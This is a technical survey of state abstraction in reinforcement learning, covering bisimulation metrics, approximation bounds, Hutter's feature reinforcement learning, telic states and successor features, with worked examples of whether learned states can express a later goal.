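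The next kind of abstraction merges states whose Q-values agree under every policy, a criterion related to the one behind value-equivalent world models. When $\gamma=0.9$, a state that gives a reward of 0.9 now and nothing later has the same value as a state that gives a reward of 1 on the next step and nothing else. An agent that merges them can still evaluate any policy for the original reward. But when $\gamma=0.8$, their values are 0.9 and 0.8, so they no longer meet the criterion. Merged states may also lead to different abstract states, so the agent isn't guaranteed to be able to evaluate policies for a second reward, even if it can compute that reward from its abstract states.

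The third kind of abstraction is coarser still and merges states that share only their optimal Q-values, a rule that Hutter applied to whole histories. The agent can tell how much value a mistake loses if it acts optimally afterwards, but it can no longer reliably evaluate a policy that is bad throughout. The fourth kind merges states that share only the best action and its value, and the fifth merges states that share only the best action.

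Walsh and colleagues illustrate the last three kinds with a small grid. A state consists of the coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and another raises the counter, with a fixed penalty. Merging by optimal Q-values keeps X, Y and the colour, because the penalty for changing the colour depends on the colour. Merging by best action and value keeps only X and Y, because changing the colour is never worthwhile. Merging by best action alone keeps only X. If the owner later wants a particular colour, only the first abstraction can express that goal. None of the three can express a goal about the counter, and bisimulation couldn't either, because the counter affects no reward.

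Merging states by best action alone can fail even for the original reward. Suppose "left" is the best action in two rooms, but it leads to a fast charger in one and a slow charger in the other, so the rooms are worth 9 and 7.2. At an earlier junction the robot chooses between the rooms, and going to the worse one gives an immediate reward of 0.5. Choosing the better room is worth $0.9\times 9=8.1$, and choosing the worse one is worth $0.5+0.9\times 7.2=6.98$. If the agent merges the rooms, it treats both choices as having the same future, so the 0.5 makes the worse one look better. With the other four kinds of abstraction, the best policy for the abstract problem is also best for the original. Q-learning, which estimates Q-values from experience, also finds an optimal policy for these four, though with the fourth kind its estimates may never settle unless the agent gathers its experience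 with a fixed policy.

In practice states rarely match exactly, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, studied what an agent loses by merging states that are only similar. They take rewards between 0 and 1. If the optimal Q-values of merged states differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action, the best abstract policy loses at most

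$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because small errors in the merged Q-values add up over future steps. The 2 arises because the agent may overrate the action it picks and underrate the best one. It can repeat this mistake at every step, which adds the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the loss is at most 2, compared with a highest possible value of 10.

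A second bound covers states whose rewards, and whose probabilities of moving to each abstract state, differ by at most $\varepsilon$. With $|S|$ raw states, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon+2\gamma\varepsilon(|S|-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

For 100 states and the same $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, the bound is about 1,800, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 10. The bound is this large because each of many probabilities may be slightly wrong, and it allows for all the errors adding up.

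Abel and colleagues also measured the loss in small simulated problems, merging states whose optimal Q-values differed by no more than a set tolerance. In a taxi problem with 626 states, the agent's value stayed at its maximum up to a tolerance of about 0.025 and then fell sharply, because an agent that loses a distinction it needs to deliver the passenger earns nothing. In a random problem with 100 states, where many policies are nearly as good as the best, the value declined smoothly.

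All these guarantees are for the reward that produced the abstraction. Merging red and blue chargers loses no value under the owner's first reward, so $\varepsilon=0$ and the bound is 0. Now let the reward be 1 per step at a red charger and 0 elsewhere, and suppose the robot comes to junctions where one corridor leads to a red charger and the other to a blue one, with red on the left at some junctions and on the right at others. The robot's abstract state is the same at both kinds of junction. A policy of always turning left then gets a return of 0 at the junctions where red is on the right, although 8.1 was possible there.

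A finer abstraction doesn't necessarily help. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, treats the choice of abstraction as a problem of data compression. Leaving out the part that also compresses actions, the agent looks for the random or deterministic encoding of states $S$ into abstract states $\bar S$ that minimises

$$I(\bar S;S)+\beta D.$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits about the raw state that the abstraction keeps, and $D$ is the average bisimulation distance between a state and its representative. A larger $\beta$ preserves more detail. Rosas also splits the error in the agent's values into two parts, one from not yet having solved the abstract problem and one from the abstraction itself, and proposes refining the abstraction as soon as the first falls below the second. On small standard problems, the method performed close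 to optimally while discarding much of the information about states and actions.

For the robot, however, the best encoding omits the colour of the fast chargers at every value of $\beta$, because keeping the colour takes up to one bit and merging red with blue adds nothing to $D$. The procedure refines only the differences that matter for the present reward.

### Bisimulation in neural networks

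An agent with a camera meets far too many images to compute a table of distances, and taking the worst case over all actions is expensive. In 2020 Castro proposed a version that follows one policy $\pi$ and uses the average reward $r^\pi$ and the average transitions $T^\pi$ under it:

$$d^\pi(s,t)=|r^\pi(s)-r^\pi(t)|+\gamma\,W_{d^\pi}\bigl(T^\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,T^\pi(\cdot\mid t)\bigr).$$

This distance bounds how much that policy's value can differ between two states. Training an encoder with it is straightforward in principle. The procedure takes pairs of situations from the agent's experience, estimates how far apart they should be, and adjusts the encoder until the ordinary geometric distance between their latent states matches the estimate.

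Deep Bisimulation for Control (Zhang et al., 2021) trains its encoder this way. Echchahed and Castro report that it made agents more robust to visual distractions, although it assumes that transitions are Gaussian. In theory, the robustness arises because the encoder can ignore differences that don't affect reward. If traffic passes behind a robot arm and affects neither the reward nor anything that leads to reward, two images that differ only in the traffic are at distance 0. An encoder that must reconstruct the whole image has to use capacity to represent every car. But "distraction" here means anything that the training reward does not depend on, so for the charging robot the paint on the fast chargers is a distraction too.

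Training of this kind often goes wrong when rewards are rare. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, restate a bound by Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong from 2021, which for the distance above becomes

$$\max_{s,t}d^\pi(s,t)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,t}|r^\pi(s)-r^\pi(t)|.$$

If $\gamma=0.9$ and average rewards never differ by more than 0.01, no two states are more than 0.1 apart. If the agent has found no reward yet, every distance is 0, and the encoder learns to give all images the same latent state.

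This collapse differs from the merging that a truly constant reward produces. If the only reward in a large building comes from one charger, the original metric separates places near the charger from those far away, because some sequence of actions reaches it. The policy-based distance depends only on what happens under the current policy, and if that policy never reaches the charger, every reward is zero. The distance between all states is then 0, which is correct for that policy but useless for finding a better one.

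As Echchahed and Castro describe, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong repaired the method in two ways. They limited the size of the latent states, which can otherwise grow without bound. To prevent collapse, they added an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates for itself, and trained a second network to infer the agent's action from two successive latent states. The encoder then has to keep whatever the agent's actions change, whether or not it affects the reward.

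This repair preserves only some of the features that other goals need. If the robot can repaint a charger, the colour before and after reveals the action, so the encoder has to represent it. If the paint never changes, its colour gives no information about the robot's actions, and the encoder can still discard it. The action-bisimulation metric of Rudolph and colleagues (2024) has the same limitation. It needs no reward, because it replaces the reward gap with a measure of what the agent controls, but it can miss a traffic light, which a car cannot control and most driving goals depend on.

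Liang and colleagues keep the reward term but replace the observed reward with a random draw from a range of rewards that a network predicts. The method keeps this range from shrinking to a single value, so two draws differ on average even where the true reward is zero. They prove that the distances between states then stay positive in expectation. In tests on simulated robot-arm tasks and mazes, the resulting agents explored better than recent alternatives.

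The theorem alone does not show that the encoder separates the right states. If the noise is equally large everywhere, it creates the same expected gap between any two states with equal predictions, and two independent draws for a single state differ just as much on average. The network's prediction of discounted reward over several steps is more informative. Once the agent has found a payoff, this prediction can separate states within a few steps of a payoff from other states.

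Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found a different weakness in the policy-based distance. Their example has two states with the same two actions. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and the other action does the reverse. If the policy chooses evenly between the actions, the average reward is one half in both states, and the distance between them is 0. An agent that merges the two states can no longer learn to take the rewarded action in each.

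Their revised distance draws an action for each state separately and averages the absolute gap between the two rewards, which gives one half instead of 0. It also lets the relative weight of rewards and next states change during training. They added these changes to two existing methods and got better policies on nine image-based control tasks and three robot-arm tasks. However, part of the new distance measures randomness in the policy. Comparing the first state with itself also gives a reward gap of one half, because the two draws may pick different actions.

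### What carries over to a second reward

How far can a second reward differ before an old abstraction becomes useless? Tao and colleagues extend the metric to states in two different decision processes, which may have different rewards. If the transitions are the same, a state under the first reward and the same state under the second are at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,a}|R_1(s,a)-R_2(s,a)|$$

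apart. They also prove a triangle inequality across processes, from which a limit on transfer follows. Suppose the two rewards never differ by more than 0.05 and $\gamma=0.9$. Each state then moves by at most 0.5, so two states that coincide under the first reward are at most 1 apart under the second. An extra 0.05 per step for red chargers, for instance, makes them strictly better than blue ones, but a robot that ignores colour loses at most 0.5 by it.

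Small changes in the reward are therefore safe, but large ones can be harmless too. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change the goal. A change does harm when the new reward separates states that the old one merged, and the size of the change alone doesn't show whether this happens. When only red chargers give a reward, the reward at the blue charger changes by 10 and the reward at the red one by 0, so the inequality allows a distance of up to 10 between them, which is their actual distance.

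Another approach is to build the abstraction from several tasks at once. Walsh and colleagues solve a sample of source tasks and keep every variable that matters in at least one of them. With enough source tasks, planning in the reduced version of a new task still gives an optimal policy for the first four kinds of abstraction. They warn that the variables may not be sufficient if the sample is small or the new task is rare. If one task in fifty depends on colour, a sample of twenty contains no such task with probability $0.98^{20}$, or about two in three, in which case the agent discards colour. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* offers a related guarantee for abstractions that hold with respect to a whole distribution of tasks. Such a guarantee is useful for typical goals but much weaker for unusual ones.

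The experimental evidence from neural networks is more limited. Echchahed and Castro cite one encouraging result, in which the policy similarity metric of Agarwal and colleagues (2021) improved generalisation across several tasks. The metric compares what policies do in two states instead of the rewards in those states, which should help most when the tasks call for similar behaviour in similar situations. The robot-arm and control experiments of 2025 and 2026 described above don't test generalisation across tasks, because each encoder was trained together with a policy and judged by how well that policy performed on the same task.

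## Feature reinforcement learning: an agent that chooses its own states

To find out which states are bisimilar, an algorithm needs the environment's transition probabilities, and an agent that starts with nothing but experience doesn't know them. Hutter proposed in 2009 that such an agent choose its states by data compression. The method, ΦMDP (for "feature Markov decision process"), looks for the feature map under which the agent's past takes the fewest bits to write down. It works in a loop:

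1. The agent records its history of observations, rewards and actions.
2. A candidate map Φ turns each moment of that history into a state.
3. The agent calculates how many bits it needs to write down the resulting states and rewards. This number is the cost of the map.
4. It changes the map a little, by splitting a state or merging some, and keeps the cheapest map found so far.
5. It estimates the transition probabilities and rewards of that map's states by counting, solves the Bellman equations and takes the best action.

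The number of bits comes from a standard result about codes. Suppose a sequence of $n$ independent draws contains $m$ different symbols, and symbol $i$ occurs $n_i$ times. An efficient code for the sequence needs about

$$\mathrm{CL}=n\,H+\frac{m-1}{2}\log_2 n,\qquad H=-\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\log_2\frac{n_i}{n}.$$

$H$ is the entropy, the average number of bits per symbol, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a symbol that never changes. The second term is the number of bits needed to write down the frequencies. With $n$ draws, we can't estimate a frequency much more precisely than to within $1/\sqrt n$, so $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits are enough for each one.

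In a Markov decision process, the states that follow a given state and action are independent draws. The agent therefore makes a separate list of successors for every state-action pair, applies the formula to each list and adds up the results. It does the same for the rewards, sorted by state, action and next state. The cost of a map, given a history $h_n$ of $n$ steps, is

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\Phi\mid h_n)=\mathrm{CL}(s_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})+\mathrm{CL}(r_{1:n}\mid s_{1:n},a_{1:n})+\mathrm{CL}(\Phi).$$

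The last term is the length of the map's description, and it favours the simpler of two maps that do equally well. An earlier version, in Hutter's *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008), had only the first two terms, which trade off against each other. A map with a single state produces a state sequence that needs no bits to describe, but it hides any pattern in the rewards. If the map keeps the entire history instead, no state ever repeats, so the agent has no recurring transitions or rewards to count.

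In Hutter's tiny example, the agent has one action and observes a coin flip of 0 or 1 at each step. The reward is twice the previous flip plus the latest one, so it is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The candidate maps keep the last $k$ flips. For simplicity, Hutter lets the reward depend only on the current state and ignores the cost of describing the map.

| Flips kept | Cost in bits | Cost after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
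| 0 | $2n+\tfrac32\log_2 n$ | 2,015 |
| 1 | $2n+4\log_2(n/2)$ | 2,036 |
| 2 | $n+12\log_2(n/4)$ | 1,096 |
| 3 | $n+40\log_2(n/8)$ | 1,279 |

With no flips in the state, the four rewards look equally likely and take two bits each to code. With two flips, the state determines the reward, so only one new flip has to be coded at each step. Keeping one flip saves a bit per step on the rewards but adds one on the states, and is slightly worse overall than keeping none. Keeping three flips predicts the rewards no better than keeping two and needs more parameters.

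### Why the learned states serve one reward

Hutter leaves observations out of the cost formula because the agent's ultimate goal is reward, and observations matter only for predicting it. The agent therefore doesn't have to model a whole camera image, but its states depend on the reward it happened to receive.

Suppose a lamp in the tiny example switches on or off at random and has no effect on the reward. Adding the lamp to the best map doubles the number of states to eight and adds one bit per step to the code length. After 1,000 steps the total is 2,279 bits instead of 1,096, and the rewards take just as many bits to code, so the agent leaves the lamp out. Even if the lamp alternated between on and off, the extra states would need more parameters, and the total would be 1,279 bits. An agent that also had to code its observations would use one bit less per step if it remembered an alternating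 lamp. The ΦMDP agent has no such reason to remember it, so an owner who later wants the lamp on cannot express that goal in terms of the agent's states.

The formula can even favor a map that leaves out a difference on which the current reward depends. Suppose the lamp now points left or right at random, and pressing the matching button gives a reward of 1. If the agent presses buttons at random and ignores the lamp, its rewards are as unpredictable as coin flips and take one bit each to encode. Adding the lamp to the state makes the rewards predictable, but encoding the lamp takes one bit per step. After 1,000 steps, the total code length is about 1,009 bits for the map without the lamp and about 1,044 for the map with it. The agent therefore keeps ignoring the lamp and gets the reward half the time, when it could get it every time.

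Hutter knew that counting the code length of the states probably penalises large state spaces too much, and he offered a second formula that codes only the rewards by summing over all possible state sequences. The second formula doesn't help with the lamp, because the rewards still look like coin flips to anyone who knows only which buttons the agent pressed.

The method's search and exploration don't depend on the formula. The search sometimes accepts a map that scores worse, so that it doesn't get stuck, and the probability of accepting one falls exponentially with the difference in score. Exploration is needed because early results can mislead the agent. If treatment A cured the first patient and treatment B killed the second, an agent that relies only on its counts will never try B again, even though the death may have been bad luck. Hutter adds an imaginary state with a very high reward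 to the agent's model and lets every action lead there with a probability that shrinks as the agent tries that action more often. The agent then tries neglected actions because its model gives them a better chance of reaching that state.

### The first working version

Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) implemented this in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*. Their maps are context trees, in which the state is a stretch of the most recent history, and the length of that stretch varies. Hutter gives the example of a tree with the states 0, 01, 011 and 111. If the latest observation is 0, that is the whole state, but if it is 1, the agent looks further back.

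The trees in the program branch on both actions and observations, so their number grows rapidly with depth. With two actions and two observations, the counting formula of Nguyen and colleagues gives 5 trees up to depth 2, 677 up to depth 4 and about 210 billion up to depth 6. They restricted the search to trees in which the current state, the action and the next observation determine the next state. They then ran ten searches in parallel, which differed in how readily they accepted a worse tree. Neighbouring searches could swap trees, so a search that accepted fewer worse trees could refine what another had found.

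They also changed the score that the agent minimizes when it chooses a map, giving the states a weight of 0.1 and the rewards 0.9, and cutting the penalty on parameters to a tenth. They added the weights to speed up the search and cope with limited data, and expected them to stop mattering once there was enough data. In the lamp-and-button task, though, the weights change which map the agent chooses, no matter how long the history is. After 1,000 steps, the map with the lamp now scores about 103 and the map without it about 901.

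The agent took 5,000 random actions, searched for the tree with the best score, and improved its policy by Q-learning on that tree's states. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with three other programs that work from histories. U-tree, from the 1990s, grows a single tree by local statistical tests. Active-LZ builds on the Lempel-Ziv compression method. MC-AIXI-CTW averages over all context trees up to a chosen depth and plans by simulating possible futures.

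In the first test, the agent moved around a four-by-four grid without any useful observations. It received a reward of 1 for entering the bottom right corner, which sent it to a random other cell. It could find the corner only by remembering its recent moves. The search found a tree with 34 states, some of which were sequences of moves towards that corner. The agent had an optimal policy after the first 5,000 steps, as did U-tree and MC-AIXI-CTW, but Active-LZ still didn't have one after 50,000 steps.

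The second test was a standard puzzle with gold behind one door and a tiger behind the other. The reward is -1 for listening, 10 for finding the gold and -100 for finding the tiger. Listening gives the right answer 85% of the time. The agent found 39 states and learned to listen twice and open the indicated door if the two answers agreed. If they disagreed, it listened once more and followed the majority. It earned a positive reward after 5,000 steps and matched MC-AIXI-CTW from 10,000 steps on.

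An agent with a longer memory could do better than this policy, which Nguyen and colleagues call optimal. After two answers that agree, the agent is right 97% of the time and gains 6.7 on average by opening the door. After a majority of two to one, it is right only 85% of the time and loses 6.5 on average. If it kept listening until one door was two answers ahead, it would earn about 1.1 per step instead of 0.3.

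In the third test, a mouse looked for cheese in a maze of eleven cells and could observe only which sides of its cell had walls, so several corridor cells looked alike. The search split exactly the observations these cells shared, using the previous action and observation, and its tree had 43 states. From 10,000 steps on, the agent did as well as MC-AIXI-CTW. In the last test, Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the agent used 89 states and again roughly equalled MC-AIXI-CTW, while U-tree and Active-LZ lost money. The new agent took minutes to run these experiments, while MC-AIXI-CTW took hours.

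These problems are small and need only a short memory. Each curve is an average of ten runs, without error bars. The reward stayed the same throughout each test, so the results show that an agent can find states for one reward, but not how well those states would work for another.

### Extreme state aggregation

ΦMDP's criterion favours states that behave roughly like a Markov decision process, a requirement similar to bisimulation. In *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, Hutter (2014) proved that an agent can act near-optimally without meeting this requirement. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that any two histories in the same fibre have optimal Q-values within $\varepsilon$ of each other for every action. Averaging the rewards and transitions over each fibre, with any weights, gives an ordinary Markov decision process on the abstract states. Its best policy loses at most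 $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the real environment. The same bound holds for merging states with similar Q-values in a Markov decision process, but here the environment may depend on its entire past.

To prove this, let $\delta$ be the largest error in the averaged model's Q-values. Discounting shrinks an error of $\delta$ in the next state's value to $\gamma\delta$, and averaging over a fibre adds at most $\varepsilon$. So $\delta\le\gamma\delta+\varepsilon$, which gives $\delta\le\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The remaining factor of $2/(1-\gamma)$ comes, as before, from choosing actions by slightly wrong Q-values at every step.

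In one of Hutter's examples, one state gives no reward and always leads to a good state, while another gives a reward of 0.24 and leads to a good state only half the time. With $\gamma=0.9$, good states have a value of 5.26, so the first state has a value of $0.9\times5.26=4.74$. The second state otherwise leads to a state with a value of 4.74, so its own value is also $0.24+0.9\times(0.5\times5.26+0.5\times4.74)=4.74$. Bisimulation separates these two states because both their rewards and their transitions differ, but Hutter's theorem allows an agent to merge them. The agent then cannot compute its original reward from its abstract state, although it can still act optimally for that reward.

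How many states does such an agent need? Hutter maps each history to the list of its optimal Q-values, one per action, rounded down to a multiple of $\varepsilon$. To lose at most $\varepsilon'$, it is enough to set $\varepsilon=\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^2/2$. Q-values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so counting the possible lists gives at most

$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|\mathcal A|}$$

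states, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. Take two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon'=1$, a loss of up to a tenth of the highest possible value. The bound is $(3/0.001)^2=3000^2$, or 9 million states. (The exact number of lists is $2001^2$, about 4 million; the formula rounds up.) This bound holds for every environment, however complicated, because it depends only on the number of actions, the discount factor and the allowed loss. With ten actions it rises to about $6\times10^{34}$.

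Hutter points out that building this map requires knowing the optimal Q-values, and anyone who knows them doesn't need the map. The theorem is useful for searching over many maps, because if one candidate nearly preserves the optimal Q-values, the search can pick it without checking whether its states form a Markov decision process. In 2014 Hutter had only sketched such a search and had no algorithm with a guarantee.

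Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes*, extended the method to merge actions as well as states. Their example is a grid that is nearly symmetrical about its diagonal, with the target in a corner on that diagonal. Going up on one side is like going right on the other, so the agent needs only about half of the cells. They then changed the lower half so that "up" moved the agent down and "down" moved it up, and adjusted the rewards to keep the Q-values the same. The two halves no longer had similar rewards and transitions, but the agent could still use the same merged states. Infinitely many combinations of rewards and transitions give these Q-values.

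So states of this kind encode only how good each action is for one reward, not where the agent is or even what its actions do. Suppose an office robot can turn left or right, and for its present job the two turns have Q-values of 8 and 5 both in the post room and on a wet terrace, so the two places share a state. If the owner now wants the robot to stay dry, no reward over its states can penalise the terrace without penalising the post room equally. Such a reward could express the new goal only by luck, for instance if the terrace had Q-values that never occur indoors.

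The agent may be unable to predict a new reward accurately even if it can compute that reward from its states. If the owner in Hutter's example starts rewarding the agent for entering a good state, the probability of doing so on the next step is 1 from one of the merged states and 1/2 from the other. The model assigns both the same probability, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

### When the best policy fits but the model picks another

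An even smaller map would merge all histories that share the same best action, but this can mislead the agent, as it did with the two charger rooms. Hutter's example needs only two raw states, 0 and 1, and two actions:

| Action | Reward in state 0 | Reward in state 1 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1/6 | 1 | always 0 |
| β | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

Let $\gamma=0$, so that only the immediate reward counts. Action α is better in both states, and a map that merges them into one can represent the policy "always α". But suppose the agent estimates each action's value by repeating it for a long time. While it repeats α, it stays in state 0 and earns 1/6 per step. While it repeats β, it spends half its time in each state and earns an average of $\tfrac12\times0+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$ per step. β therefore has the higher estimated value in the model.

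The comparison goes wrong because the agent tries α only in the poorer state. If it chose each action by a coin flip while gathering data, it would try both actions in the same mixture of states, and α would appear better. The example is also a weaker objection than it seems, because β earns more per step in the long run and α is better only for an agent that discounts heavily. Hutter's example works for any $\gamma$ below 2/5, and others exist for every discount factor.

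The model goes wrong here because the two merged states have very different optimal values, 1/6 and 1. Hutter proved that the averaged model does find the best policy if merged histories share the best action and exactly the same optimal value. A map that merges histories this way would need far fewer states than one based on a list of Q-values, because the number of states would grow only in proportion to the number of actions. Whether approximately equal values are enough was an open problem in 2014. Majeed and Hutter later found that their guarantee for merging by similar Q-values doesn't carry over to merging by similar state values, for which they could prove only a weaker result.

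### Goals that define the states

In Hutter's work the agent receives rewards and looks for states that suit them. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, reverse the order. They start from a goal in Bowling and colleagues' sense, a preference between distributions over histories. If $\sim_g$ links distributions that the goal $g$ ranks equally, the states are the classes

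$$\mathcal S_g=\Delta(\mathcal H)/\!\sim_g,$$

where $\Delta(\mathcal H)$ is the set of all distributions over histories. In this framework the goal is always expressible, because its states are by definition the differences that matter to it. Amir and colleagues call them telic states, from the Greek word for an end or purpose.

Amir and colleagues applied the idea to an existing experiment with rats. A rat smelled an odour and then poked its nose into one of two wells for sugar water. The odour indicated whether the left well, the right well or either one would give sugar water. In each block of trials, one well gave a larger or faster reward than the other, and the rats had to find out which. Amir and colleagues assumed that a rat's goal was a weighted sum of three differences: large minus small rewards, short minus long delays, and right minus left pokes. Histories of the same length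 with the same sum belong to the same telic state, so the telic state is just a running score. For a rat that cares equally about size and delay, getting three more large rewards than small ones leads to the same state as getting three more short delays than long ones.

The fitted weights on amount and delay were significantly larger for real rats than for simulated ones that chose at random, but the weight on side was not. This is weak evidence about the rats' own states. The goal is a weighted sum and the fit fixes only the overall size of the weights, so the best weights are each rat's average surplus of large drinks, short waits and right pokes, scaled to a standard length. They describe what the rats obtained and don't show that a rat treats two histories with the same score as the same situation.

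When the goal changes, a ΦMDP agent keeps its old states until it has collected enough new rewards for another map to score better. Until then, a reward that depends on a difference the old states omit looks like noise. The agent can recover because it keeps its raw history and can rerun the search on it. An agent whose states are rounded Q-values must first learn new Q-values, and every boundary between its states may then move.

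Telic states change as soon as the goal does. In an example from Amir and colleagues, someone crossing a busy road attends to the crossing and the signal, but if the same person were hailing a taxi, they would attend to the type of vehicle and whether it was free. Telic states stay the same if the reward values change but the goal doesn't. For example, halving every reward doesn't affect them, but it halves the Q-values, so some of Hutter's states merge if the rounding stays the same.

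The agent may still be unable to pursue the new goal at once. Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, consider an agent that can change its policy only by a limited amount at a time. If the goal moves too far from what the agent does now, the preferred state is out of reach, and their algorithm inserts an intermediate state as a stepping stone. In their example, a random walk of 30 steps should end in one region and avoid another, and they report that moving the centre of the target from 2 to 2.5 puts the preferred state out of reach.

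By the paper's own formulas, an agent that halves the spread of its steps and drifts slightly towards the new target achieves a margin of about 0.2, above the required 0.1, and uses less than half of the allowed change of one bit per step. The example therefore shows how the algorithm is meant to work but gives no evidence that this agent needed it.

In 2025 Amir and colleagues also predicted that agents with telic states would learn faster than reward-driven ones on tasks that give a single reward at the end for visiting several places in order and within time limits. They assume that the agent already has a detailed representation of its goal, which is much of what a reward-driven agent has to discover. Their framework also takes the set of possible observations as given, so a robot without a colour sensor cannot form a telic state for red chargers.

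None of these experiments changed the goal and measured how quickly the states changed in response. The rat experiment comes closest, since the better well changed from block to block, but the rats could have had the same goal throughout, which was to get sugar water sooner and in larger amounts.

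## Goals written as combinations of learned features

The agents described so far learned their states from a reward they were already receiving. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent first learns without any reward, either by acting in an environment or from recordings of behaviour there. It then receives a reward function and has to act well without further training or planning.

Most of these methods build on the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. It records how often an agent following a given policy can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted (Jeen, 2024, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*). Multiplying each count by the reward in that state and adding up the results gives the policy's value. The counts don't depend on the reward, so the agent can reuse them for any reward.

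A robot with a camera has too many states to count. Successor features, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace the counts with discounted sums of $d$ features $\phi(s)$:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a,\,\pi\Bigr].$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s)=\phi(s)^\top z$, then the same weights give the Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top z$. The set of all such rewards is the span of the features.

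A new reward rarely lies exactly in the span, so the agent uses the weights that minimise the average squared error over its training data. This is ordinary linear regression:

$$z_r=\bigl(\mathbb E[\phi\phi^\top]\bigr)^{-1}\,\mathbb E[r\,\phi].$$

The weighted sum $\phi^\top z_r$ is the projection of the reward onto the features. The agent then follows the policy it has learned for that projection,

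$$\pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a\,\psi(s,a,z)^\top z,$$

where $\psi(s,a,z)$ is a network trained to output the successor features of $\pi_z$ for many different weights $z$.

### A goal that projects to the wrong place

Suppose a robot in a row of four cells can step left, step right or stay. Its training data contain each cell equally often. Its two features are a constant 1 and its position, which is −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. Its owner wants it to be in the second cell, so the reward is 1 there and 0 elsewhere.

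The average of reward times the constant feature is 0.25, and the average of reward times position is $-0.5/4=-0.125$. The average squared position is 1.25, and the two features are uncorrelated, so the weights are 0.25 and $-0.125/1.25=-0.1$. The projection $0.25-0.1x$ equals 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the four cells. The robot therefore goes to the first cell and stays there, where it receives no reward.

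The robot's value estimates are wrong even though its successor features are correct. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and suppose the robot starts in the third cell. If it goes to the first cell and stays, the discounted sum of the constant is 10 and that of the position is −12.1, so the estimated value is $0.25\times10+0.1\times12.1=3.71$. If it goes to the second cell and stays, the constant still sums to 10 but the position sums to only −4, so the estimate is 2.9. The true values are 0.9 and 9, respectively.

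No other weights would help, because a weighted sum of a constant and the position is a straight line, which is either flat or highest at one end. Each cell has its own position, so the features distinguish every cell, and a reward that could be any function of them could express this goal. Weighted sums can express only three goals: go left, go right, or have no preference.

| Goal | True reward | Projection | What the robot does |
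|---|---|---|---|
| Be in the second cell | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | Goes to the first cell |
| Be in one of the middle cells | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 everywhere | Has no preference |
| Be in one of the end cells | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 everywhere | Has no preference |

The last two goals are opposites, yet they have the same projection.

The projection also depends on how much of the training data comes from each cell. Suppose 70% of the data come from the first cell and 10% from each of the others. The average position is then −0.9, so the second cell lies to its right. The regression line now slopes upwards, and the same request sends the robot to the fourth cell.

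Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, bound the value that an agent can lose in this way. For an agent with perfectly learned successor features, the bound is

$$\max_{s,a}\bigl|Q^*_r(s,a)-Q^{\pi}_r(s,a)\bigr|\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s\bigl|r(s)-\phi(s)^\top z_r\bigr|.$$

Replacing the reward with its projection changes any policy's value by at most the largest difference between the two rewards, divided by $1-\gamma$. The factor of 2 arises for the same reason as in the bounds for merged states.

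In the four cells, the largest gap is $1-0.3=0.7$, so the bound is 14, although no policy there can lose more than 10. If the robot gets the squared position as a third feature, the projection becomes 0.15, 0.55, 0.45 and −0.15. The largest gap is still 0.45 and the bound is 9, but the robot now goes to the second cell and loses nothing, because the projection has the same best policy as the reward even though their values differ.

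Whether following the projection is the best way to use the weights depends on which goals the designer expects. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) treats $z$ as a code for the reward. A fixed-length code has to group different rewards together, and the best policy for a code is the one that is optimal for the average of the rewards that share it. If the reward in each state is independent random noise, this average is exactly the projection.

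If the designer knows that every goal will be a single cell, the agent can do better. Each cell then gives a different weight on position (−0.3, −0.1, 0.1 or 0.3), so an agent trained on such goals could learn that −0.1 means the second cell. Such training doesn't help when the goal is the two middle cells or the two end cells, because those two goals have the same code and so no policy can serve both.

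### Forward-backward representations

Successor features need someone to choose $\phi$, or a separate method to learn it. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed forward-backward representations, which learn both parts together. One network, $F(s,a,z)$, summarises where the policy $\pi_z$ leads after action $a$ in state $s$. Another, $B(s')$, summarises the ways to reach $s'$. Training adjusts them until their product approximates the discounted number of visits to $s'$:

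$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s').$$

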